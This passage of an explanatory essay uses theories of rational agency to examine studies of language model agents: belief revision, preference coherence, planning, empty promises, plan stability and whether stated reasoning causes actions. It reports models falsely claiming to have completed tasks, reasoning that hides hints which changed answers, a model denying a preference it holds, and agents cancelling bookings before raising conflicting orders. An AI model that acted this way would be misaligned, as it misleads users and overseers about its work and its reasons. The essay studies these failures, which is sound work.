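The correlations for the tabulated models ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion weights. Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 between a model's score and the logarithm of its size. A model could score high without changing its odds by the right amount, and every model changed them too little. Even the best ones moved only about half as far as they should have on a logarithmic scale. If the evidence should have taken even odds to 4 to 1, one of these models would typically have moved to 2 to 1, a probability of 67% instead of 80%.

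These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small and had learned only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view they were not yet required to be coherent. The upward trend is more informative than the scores, although it doesn't show what happens in much larger models or after further training. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the measure to beliefs that models state while playing games and to beliefs that probes read from their activations, which is closer to an agent's situation.

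An agent also has to abandon beliefs that turn out to be false. *AGM-Bench* tests this with 2,400 artificial scenarios, based on a theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Suppose the travel software learns that the airline has cancelled the 18:00 flight. It should accept the news, keep its beliefs consistent, and change no more of them than it has to, so it should still believe that the professor has a hotel room.

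All seven models in the study usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they systematically changed more than they needed to and disturbed unrelated beliefs. They had more trouble with repeated revisions. They held on to information that a later message had withdrawn, as if a program still listed a flight as cancelled after the airline had corrected its mistake, and they dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

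Hofweber and colleagues had doubted that norms of belief revision applied to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence to a language model. This is less of a problem for an agent that reads replies from an airline. The results for repeated revision are the most worrying for such an agent, since much of its work is handling one update after another. But the reasoning models tested in the benchmark date from early 2025, and a program that kept the current bookings in a table would reduce what the model has to track.

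### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

A model might report sensible probabilities and then ignore them when it decides what to do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition. In a separate session, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.

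If a model's stated probability of heart disease reflects all its information about a patient's condition, then its decision to diagnose the disease or not should reveal nothing more about that condition. Suppose the model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model must have used information that the 30% left out.

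All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, counting GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with high reasoning as two models. The failures were mostly small. For Llama 4 Scout, knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average. For the other models, the reduction was around 5 or 6%, and for two of them the margin of error included zero.

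Yamin and colleagues also checked whether higher stated probabilities of illness shifted a model's decisions towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with this pattern but inconclusive, and Llama's decisions on the fever cases violated it. The test looks for any set of values for missed illnesses and false alarms that would fit a model's decisions, so the researchers did not have to assume those values.

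Their last test involved only probabilities. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having high blood pressure, and puts the risk of disease at 40% with high blood pressure and 10% without, it should put the overall risk at 25%. The models typically missed such totals by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the real data, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well at matching decisions to probabilities did not necessarily do well here. A model's beliefs can therefore guide its actions without being fully coherent, as people's often do. Passing the first two tests would not prove that a model held the beliefs it reported, since a sufficiently capable model might misreport its beliefs consistently.

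### Cycles that disappear with size

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each comparison with the options in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value, or utility, and a spread:

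probability of choosing x over y = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(spread of x + spread of y))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability, and the spread is a variance, which allows the model's choices to vary. If one outcome's average is 1 higher than the other's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose it about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger, and cycles became rarer. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

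Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference when asked directly.

Goldstein's explanation of when cycles arise suggests why there were so few, although his argument might lead one to expect far more. If a model's rival rankings mostly agree, for example in ranking a saved life above a parrot, no cycle will appear however the probability is divided among them. The 500 outcomes included many such easy comparisons. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences also survived translation into seven languages and changes to the wording and labels, but objects that they change with the setting in which people deploy the model. For an agent, that matters more than surface details such as capitalization.

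### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used harder comparisons. They asked seven models with public weights which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They used 50 items of each kind and presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

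Their test is stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time. These choices don't form a cycle, but a model with one ranking and the same amount of noise in every judgement would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models violated this condition more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. There were also cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

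Mazeika and colleagues' model differs slightly from the one this test rules out, because it lets the amount of noise vary between outcomes. If a language model's judgements of A vary a lot while its judgements of B and C hardly vary, it could violate the condition and still have a single ranking. A genuine cycle is harder to reconcile with a single ranking, because their model also implies that the outcome rated higher on average should be preferred more than half the time.

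Chawla and colleagues' explanation is essentially Goldstein's mechanism. They suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking, and did best on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The answers from Gemma 4 31B, one of the newest language models in the study, fit a single ranking on the moral dilemmas but needed about three for the jokes. Human answers to the moral dilemmas needed between two and three, but those answers came from many people.

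Several rankings do not necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. A version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The researchers also say that they have not confirmed the rankings by examining the models' reasoning or activations, and that related errors across comparisons could produce similar data.

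A more practical concern comes from programs that use a language model to estimate how much a customer would pay for various options and then choose on the customer's behalf. If the model estimates that the professor would pay 300 euros for the morning flight and 250 for the evening one, but 120 to switch from evening to morning, the program can't satisfy all three judgements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models with flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies, so no single set of values could fit the judgements. These judgements concern somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own are incoherent, but Marta's replacement would need judgements of this kind.

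### Preferences that do not motivate

A desire is supposed to move an agent to act, but a ranking of outcomes might not. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited rankings from seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4% of choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, or translated Chinese into English, for a supposed competition. Each model was told that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

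Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work they produced when the researchers urged them to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without such urging. Their work got worse when success was attached to a harmful cause, so they did not ignore what the prize would pay for.

This is a serious problem for treating the rankings as desires, because someone who cared much more about one outcome than another would usually try harder for it when they could. One could reply that the models consider a translation worth doing well whoever benefits, as a doctor treats every patient with the same care. The experiment also tested only the quality of writing, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences did predict the donations they recommended and the requests they refused.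 So the rankings may guide what a model chooses or advises without affecting how hard it works. Even so, coherent choices on a questionnaire are weak evidence of what a model will pursue as an agent.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

An agent that fails may be pursuing the wrong thing consistently or doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard result from statistics:

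error = bias² + variance

Suppose the drive to the airport takes 90 minutes. If travel software always estimates 60, its average squared error is 900, all of it due to bias. If it estimates 60 half the time and 100 the other half, the average estimate is 80, so the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 400. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0% in the first case and 80% in the second.

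Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, safety questions or programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were more scattered, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. The larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended, less clearly, to be more scattered on the hardest ones.

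Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The models they tested are now old, and the tasks had agreed right answers, so we can infer little from the results about an agent that learned the wrong goal in training.

Their measure captures whether separate runs of one model behave like a single agent with settled aims, and on long tasks these models did so less and less. This differs from plan consistency. If the software double-booked the professor in the same way every time, its error-incoherence would be zero. The figure could be high if the software made a different but consistent plan on each run and most of the plans failed.

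Averaging several attempts helps because it divides the variance by the number of attempts. By averaging ten estimates of the drive to the airport, the software could reduce the variance to a tenth. It can't do the same with bookings, because making ten would mean paying for ten tickets.

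## Whether language model agents make possible plans and carry them out

An agent that books travel can buy the ticket only once, so its plan has to work the first time. Several recent studies test whether language model agents make workable plans and then carry them out. Researchers can't observe an agent's intentions directly, but they can measure a rough counterpart to each of Bratman's requirements.

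| Requirement | What researchers can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with beliefs | Whether every step of a plan is possible, given the facts of the task | Whether the agent believed those facts |
| Consistency among intentions | Whether the agent notices that it can't carry out all its orders | Whether it intended to carry out all of them |
| Means-end coherence | Whether an agent that promises a result takes the step it needs to take now | Whether the promise expressed an intention |
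| Stability | Whether the agent carries out the steps of a plan in order | Whether it had a good reason to depart from the plan |

### Checking a plan step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave models 50 planning tasks described in ordinary English. The researchers had also specified each task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The models never saw this formal version. A checking program used it to go through each plan one action at a time. If s₀ is the starting situation and sₜ is the situation after action aₜ, a plan of T actions is valid when

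every aₜ is possible in sₜ₋₁, and s_T meets the goal

Some of the tasks involve assigning batches of web traffic to servers, and a server can accept another batch only if its load is below its capacity. Suppose a server has a capacity of 3 and a load of 2, and a plan assigns it two more batches. The first assignment is possible, but it raises the load to 3, so the server is at capacity and can't accept the second. Either assignment would have been possible without the other, just as any two of Marta's three purchases fitted her budget.

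This check is stricter than testing whether the agent reached its goal, since an agent can get there after a step that should have been impossible. But it compares plans with the facts, whereas Bratman's requirement concerns beliefs. The English descriptions included all the relevant facts, and only the agent's own actions changed the situation. A model that planned an impossible step had therefore misunderstood a rule, lost track of the situation, or planned something that its own beliefs ruled out. Only the last is inconsistent in Bratman's sense, and the check doesn't show which of the three happened.

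The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.0 models in 1,800 runs. In two thirds of the runs, the model wrote a complete plan in advance, using one of six prompting methods. GPT-4o achieved the best result when it reasoned in text before answering, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). Across all the models and methods, 89% of the failed plans contained an impossible step. Few plans had only possible steps and still missed the goal, so the models' main difficulty was keeping track of what each action required. More elaborate prompting did not help much. A method that had the model search through alternative partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens (units of text) as asking for a plan, and it lowered success for three of the four models.

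### Why acting should be no harder than planning ahead

In the other 600 runs, the models worked as agents. They could call tools to inspect the situation or change it, and an impossible action ended the run. All four models did worse than when they planned ahead. The best agent, again using GPT-4o, solved 16 of the 40 tasks, or 40%.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the tasks themselves can't explain this drop. Take any system that plans ahead. We can turn it into an agent that first makes four calls to read the full description of the task, then works out a plan without touching anything, then carries out the plan one action at a time, and finally declares that it has finished. The agent starts in the same situation for which it made the plan, and each action has the same effect that the checking program would calculate. If the plan was valid, the agent will therefore succeed.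 The only other condition is that it doesn't run out of calls:

4 + number of actions in the plan + 1 ≤ number of calls allowed

The researchers allowed three times as many calls as there were actions in the shortest possible plan, with a minimum of 20. For a task that takes ten actions, the limit was 30 calls, and the agent in the proof would need only 15. Every successful plan the models wrote in advance would have fitted within the limit.

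So the fault lies with the agents, but an agent includes the program that runs the model. These programs prompted the model for a little reasoning and one call at a time, which may have made it less likely to work out a whole plan first. Although their instructions advised them to inspect the situation when unsure, the agents inspected it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never inspected it before acting.

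The researchers compare these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which did not stop to reconsider. The comparison is only partly right, because the bold agents made a whole plan before acting, whereas these agents seem to have committed to single actions without a plan. Ending the run after one impossible action is also harsh, since an airline's website would usually reject an impossible booking and let the agent try again.

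### What newer models can plan

The researchers deliberately chose models without special training in long reasoning, and those models are now old. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer ones on 360 much harder tasks, including block-stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of them. The best conventional planning program solved 234 within its half-hour limit per task, and GPT-5 solved 205. Among older models, GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

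Familiar words helped the best models only a little. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. In its reasoning text, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training data. But on three of the four kinds it did not recognise, it did almost as well as it had with the original names, and it solved only four fewer tasks of the fourth kind.

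Recent models still vary in how well they plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averaged about 97% on an older and easier set of planning problems. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than as part of a system built around formal planning. That system solved every problem in three of the four groups.

The best models can therefore now do far better than 78% when they plan ahead. But Corrêa and colleagues gave their models the formal description itself and asked only for a written plan, so their results don't show whether the gap between planning and acting has closed.

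### Giving up on what can't be done

An agent that believes its goal is impossible should drop it, as Cohen and Levesque's theory also requires. Ten of the 50 tasks in the formal study had no solution. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. The models correctly reported that there was no solution in 32 of 360 runs on these tasks, or 8.9%. They wrongly reported impossibility in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, so they were not simply reluctant to give up on tasks they found hard. Over half of the correct reports from models planning ahead came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up.

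Newer models are better at this but still make many mistakes. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, started with tasks that three strong models could complete and removed the tools that all three had used. For example, if every successful run of a booking task had used the payment tool, they would remove it. They then instructed nine models to judge, before starting, whether each of the 1,036 resulting tasks was feasible.

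GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, while the worst model, a small version of Qwen3.5, went ahead with 73.9%. Models that completed more of the solvable tasks were not reliably better at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most solvable tasks, 59.6% against GPT-5.5's 51.1%, but went ahead with more than twice as many impossible ones. Cheng and colleagues also report that dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average share of impossible tasks attempted from 54.6% to 17.5%.

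Some of these apparent errors may be due to the researchers wrongly labelling tasks as impossible. People who checked a sample of the tasks confirmed that about 94% were impossible, and several models produced correct answers without the missing tools. In most cases, though, the list of available tools was enough to show that the task was impossible. Whether the agents were irrational or just inattentive depends on whether they had worked this out and still intended to complete the task.

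### Contradictory orders

An agent that receives incompatible orders can report the conflict instead of acting on them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was fine, and the other contained a single problem, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradiction. An agent got credit for a pair only if it completed the good version and refused or asked for clarification on the bad one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random would score at most 25%.

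The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On the pairs testing contradictory instructions, the models on average completed 90% of the good versions but held back on only 41% of the bad ones. Opus 4.7 got both versions right in 68.6% of these pairs, GPT-5.5 in 40.6% and GPT-4o in 14.6%.

In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction. Their intentions may still have been consistent, since they may have planned the cancellation and left the rebooking for later, and Bratman allows partial plans of this kind. But an agent that can't undo a cancellation has a good reason to check first that the rest of the plan can work.

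Some of the bad versions contained a problem that an agent could discover only while using its tools, such as two records that disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned evidence of the problem. The agent may have failed to understand the evidence or failed to act on it, and the count does not distinguish the two.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

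People can't sincerely promise to do something they believe they won't be able to do. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't send a reminder the next morning, but it might still write "I'll remind you tomorrow." *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or program can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up, so a tester can check without waiting until the next day.

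In one test, models received 293 requests, such as to set a reminder, have a colleague call back, or remember an allergy for next time. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights first received the requests with no tools and no information about whether they would run again. They failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most failures were empty promises, but 8.7% of all replies falsely claimed that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. A much more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% of its replies. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted.

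GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Tang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human readers and found that it tended to count too many failures. Even after they discounted every reply that might be a false alarm, at least 31.5% of the open models' replies were failures. The gap is still large, which suggests that empty promises are mainly a weakness of small models.

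A model may make an empty promise because it has a false belief about its own abilities. The researchers then told the models that they ran only when a user sent a message and could not contact anyone afterwards. The open models' failure rate fell to 25.0%, so missing information explains nearly half of their failures. In the remaining failures, the models still promised or claimed something that the prompt had ruled out. Those replies are better evidence that what the models say is inconsistent with what they believe, provided that they had taken in the new information.

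Another version of the experiment tests something close to means-end coherence. The researchers gave the models a tool that could schedule reminders, but a model had to use it before finishing its reply, much as Marta had to ask for the passport number before midnight. Excluding replies that mainly asked a question, such as what time the user wanted the reminder, the open models failed to use the tool for 7.6% of the promises that required it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The test did not check whether reminders were set for the right time, so some of the promises it counted as kept may not have been.

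Telling the models about their situation did not reduce these failures. Instructing them to schedule the action immediately or admit that they could not worked better overall, but it made them refuse more reminders that they could have set. The most effective remedy was to have the model rewrite any reply that the checker had flagged. Rewriting removes the promise but leaves the user without the reminder they wanted. On the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, giving up the end is still a coherent response.

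### Scoring 21,120 programming runs

Stability takes longer to test, because an agent has to keep to a plan through many steps. Programs that fix software bugs often tell the model to follow a standard plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check that the patch works. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by four models under this plan and seven variations, including no plan at all. They scored each run on three measures:

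coverage = planned phases that appear in the run ÷ planned phases

order = the most phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ all phases in either the plan or the run

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent first tried to reproduce the bug at step 1, first searched for the faulty code at step 5, first patched it at step 8 and first checked the patch at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. In the planned order, those first appearances are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. If we leave out the 5, the remaining three are in order, so the order measure is 3/4. The agent did nothing outside the plan, which makes fidelity 1. The score is therefore

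(1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The run failed to fix the bug despite its high score. In another failed run, the agent found the code, patched it and stopped. That run's coverage and order are both 1/2, and its score is about 0.63. Leaving out a phase thus lowers the score twice, through both coverage and order, while carrying out every phase a little out of order lowers it only slightly.

Across all the models, following the standard plan was correlated with fixing more bugs, though only two models showed a statistically clear difference in how closely they followed it between successful and failed runs. If anything, GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan more closely when it failed. It often skipped reproducing easy bugs and kept to the full plan for hard ones, so its departures from the plan may have been sensible.

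Repeating the plan every five steps helped all the models fix more bugs and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original instructions lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. If so, the agent's ability to keep to its plan partly depends on a program that repeats it, much as some people depend on calendars to keep to theirs.

### Obedience, habit and intention

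A high compliance score does not show that an agent intended to follow the plan. It may have been obeying an instruction, or doing what its training had made it likely to do anyway. Even when it was given no plan, Devstral-small, a model trained for programming, usually went through the four standard phases in order, so its high compliance can't all be due to the instructions.

In the variations, the models also did not always follow the plan they were given. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced it anyway. When the plan told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it tended to reproduce the bug first. These models seem to have general habits that can override the plan for a particular task.

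An agent can obey an instruction and also intend to carry it out, as Marta does when she books the trip for her employer. But the compliance score records only which kinds of action an agent took and in what order. It doesn't show whether the plan guided the agent's choice of means or made the agent stop considering alternatives.

Researchers could investigate whether an agent has adopted a plan as its own by removing the original instruction from the model's input partway through a run, while leaving the model's own reasoning text in place. If the agent continued with the plan and found new means when a step failed, that would be some evidence that it had adopted the plan. If it reverted to its usual habits, it had probably only been following the instruction.

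### Whether models keep to plans they wrote themselves

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, avoided some of this problem by having each model write its own plan. The plan became part of the model's input, and the model then chose its actions one at a time, with nothing forcing it to follow the plan. A program checked whether all the declared steps it could score appeared in order among the agent's actions, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

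| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The models kept to long plans less often than short ones. This is partly what we should expect, because a longer plan gives an agent more chances to slip. If an agent carries out each step as planned with the same independent probability, then

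chance of keeping the whole plan = (chance of keeping one step)^(number of steps)

On WebArena, DeepSeek kept 68.7% of its plans with four or five steps, which implies a chance of about 92% for each step. The formula then predicts 47% for a plan of nine steps. DeepSeek kept 45% of its plans with eight to ten steps, so the formula is enough to explain its lower reliability on those plans. On the household tasks, Gemma kept 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven, for which the formula predicts about 36%. The tasks with longer plans may have been harder, and the limit of 24 actions per run may also have cut some of those plans short.

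These percentages are less precise than they look, because it is often unclear, even to a careful reader, whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people who judged a sample of 100 household runs agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The checking program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

All three models are small or built for speed, and those in the programming study are older. The strongest current models write much better plans and may also keep to them much more reliably, but neither study tested whether they do.

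A model might also write a plan without intending to carry it out. Oota and colleagues asked for a plan, and a model can write one on request as easily as it can write a recipe. Having a plan made little difference to success on the household tasks. DeepSeek completed 48% of them with a plan and 44% without, and Qwen completed 54% either way. If the plans barely guided the agents, the agents had no settled intention to keep, so departing from the plans was not a failure of stability.

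### When leaving the plan is reasonable

An agent may also leave its plan because it has learned something new. A model that plans a household task in advance doesn't know where everything is. Suppose it plans to go to the kitchen counter, pick up a mug and wash it, but finds the mug already in the sink. It can sensibly skip the trip to the counter, but a checker that looks for every declared step would count this as a failure to follow the plan. A good test of stability would count only departures that the agent's new information couldn't justify.

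*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to score several aspects of an agent's work separately. One score measures whether the agent's actions match its plan, including any steps it has replanned. Another measures whether the plan was good and, if the agent changed it, whether the new plan deals with whatever prompted the change. An agent can therefore score well on the first measure even if its plan was bad.

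On a set of research tasks, the full group of judges found 95% of the errors that people had marked, compared with at most 55% for a single general judge. The two planning judges can assess only plans that the agent has written down, so Jia and colleagues left them out for agents that did not record any.

If revisions count as part of the plan, an agent can also score well easily by rewriting the plan to match whatever it was about to do. Something similar may have happened in one version of Oota and colleagues' system, which revised the remaining steps after each observation. Its agents completed 100% of their planned steps on the household tasks, probably in part because the plan kept changing to suit the situation. To distinguish reasonable revision from drift, a tester would need to give some agents new information that is relevant to the plan and others new information that isn't, and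 see which agents change their plans.

### When a program keeps the plan

Oota and colleagues also had an ordinary program enforce the structure of each plan. The program could carry out a fixed list of steps, revise the list as it went, divide the task into subgoals, or try several complete plans and pick the best result. The most successful of these methods raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs.

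Keeping plans doesn't explain all of these results. In the household test, the agents tried several plans, each in a fresh copy of the house, and chose among the outcomes, which a travel program can't do with real tickets. Repeated attempts are not what Bratman means by stability, though they don't explain the whole gain, since agents that made three attempts without a plan still did clearly worse.

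Carrying out a fixed list without revising it is closer to what he means, but it helped less consistently. DeepSeek's success on the household tasks rose only from 48% to 56%, and Qwen's from 54% to 55%. Gemma's rose from 15% to 52%, but it had done very badly when left to choose its own actions. The researchers also picked the best method after seeing the results. When DeepSeek chose the method itself, it completed 72% of the household tasks, but on WebArena it did slightly worse than without enforcement.

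Enforcement also makes it unclear whether the agent keeps its own plan. The model wrote the plan, but the program made sure the steps happened in order, and without the program the same model often departed from its plans. If the agent is the model alone, it did not keep its plan. If the agent is the whole system, as in Perrier and Bennett's comparison with a company, the plan may be stable because one part of the system is there to keep it stable. The second description seems better for a system that always runs with the program, since its users rely on what the whole system does.

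Even then, the plan's stability may not be of the right kind. A program that carries out a fixed list can't reconsider a bad plan, even when it has reason to. The version that revises its list can reconsider, but it relies on the model to decide when a change is needed, so its plans are only as stable as the model's judgement.

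## Whether the reasons a model gives produce what it does

An agent can carry out its plan perfectly and still misstate why it did so. Suppose the travel software books the 18:00 flight and writes that it chose it because the conference opens at nine on Friday. According to Davidson, that was its reason only if its representation of the opening time helped cause the booking. The representation must also have caused the booking in the right way, which philosophers have found hard to define.

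### Causes of the wrong kind

In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire gives him a reason to let go and causes him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Bill Brewer, discussing the same example, says it would be misleading at best to explain that the climber dropped her partner because she was fed up with holding his weight.

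A causal chain can also go wrong after the action has begun. In another of Davidson's examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the noise sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which kills the person he was aiming at. The man fired intentionally but did not kill intentionally, because the death did not come about as he had planned.

That explanation does not help with the climber, who never began to act. Several philosophers reply that an intentional movement must be sensitive to circumstances. Someone dropping the man on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would deal with a safety latch if he noticed one. The frightened climber would do neither. Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, discusses Markus Schlosser's related proposal that the movement must be responsive to the desire. Harry Frankfurt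 thought that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement as it happens. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could complete the analysis.

Language models can have their own kind of deviant causal chain. Suppose the travel software writes "An evening arrival would suit him best", and the word "evening" makes it pick the only flight the airline lists under that word. It would have picked the same flight after writing "An evening arrival would be far too late." The sentence caused the booking and supported it, but the software did not book the flight for the reason in the sentence.

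A convincing test would have to show that the stated reason affects the action and that the action changes appropriately when the reason changes. If the conference moves to Friday afternoon, for example, switching to a Friday morning flight would be appropriate, but switching to a flight to Oslo would not. The test would also have to rule out the possibility that something else causes the action and the stated reason merely accompanies it.

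Experimenters also have to decide whether to vary the consideration or the sentence that reports it. Davidson requires the *consideration* to cause the action, but the sentence need not. The software might choose the 18:00 flight because of the opening time while processing the request, and write the explanation afterwards. Deleting the explanation would then not change the choice, even though the explanation was true. Many experiments on language models test only whether the sentence affects the action.

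### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The simplest experiments add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that even models trained to reason at length often disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it.

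In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one option as correct. If a model answers A without a hint and B when the hint favours B, the hint changed its answer, whereas if it answers B both times, the answer matches the hint but didn't change because of it. A reader who sees only the answer given with the hint, and the reasoning for it, may be unable to tell these cases apart.

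The researchers excluded answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint and trained probes on the models' activations. Probes that used activations from before the reasoning began predicted whether the hint would change a model's answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could by reading all the reasoning. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, but an omission is different from a false reason. An expert's opinion is a good reason to choose an answer, so a model that follows it may be responding to a reason while citing others. The arguments it cites may also have influenced the answer, since the experiment varies only the hint. A probe's success does not show that the model used the information the probe found. For two of the models, probes could usually identify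 the option the hint had favoured even when the answer had not followed the hint.

### Deleting and corrupting the reasoning

A more direct method is to alter the reasoning text itself. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) repeated both kinds of experiment on five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

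Replacing the model's reasoning with mistaken reasoning had a larger effect. On a task about spotting anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, although the models hardly needed reasoning for that task. So written reasoning can change an answer that the model would have reached without it.

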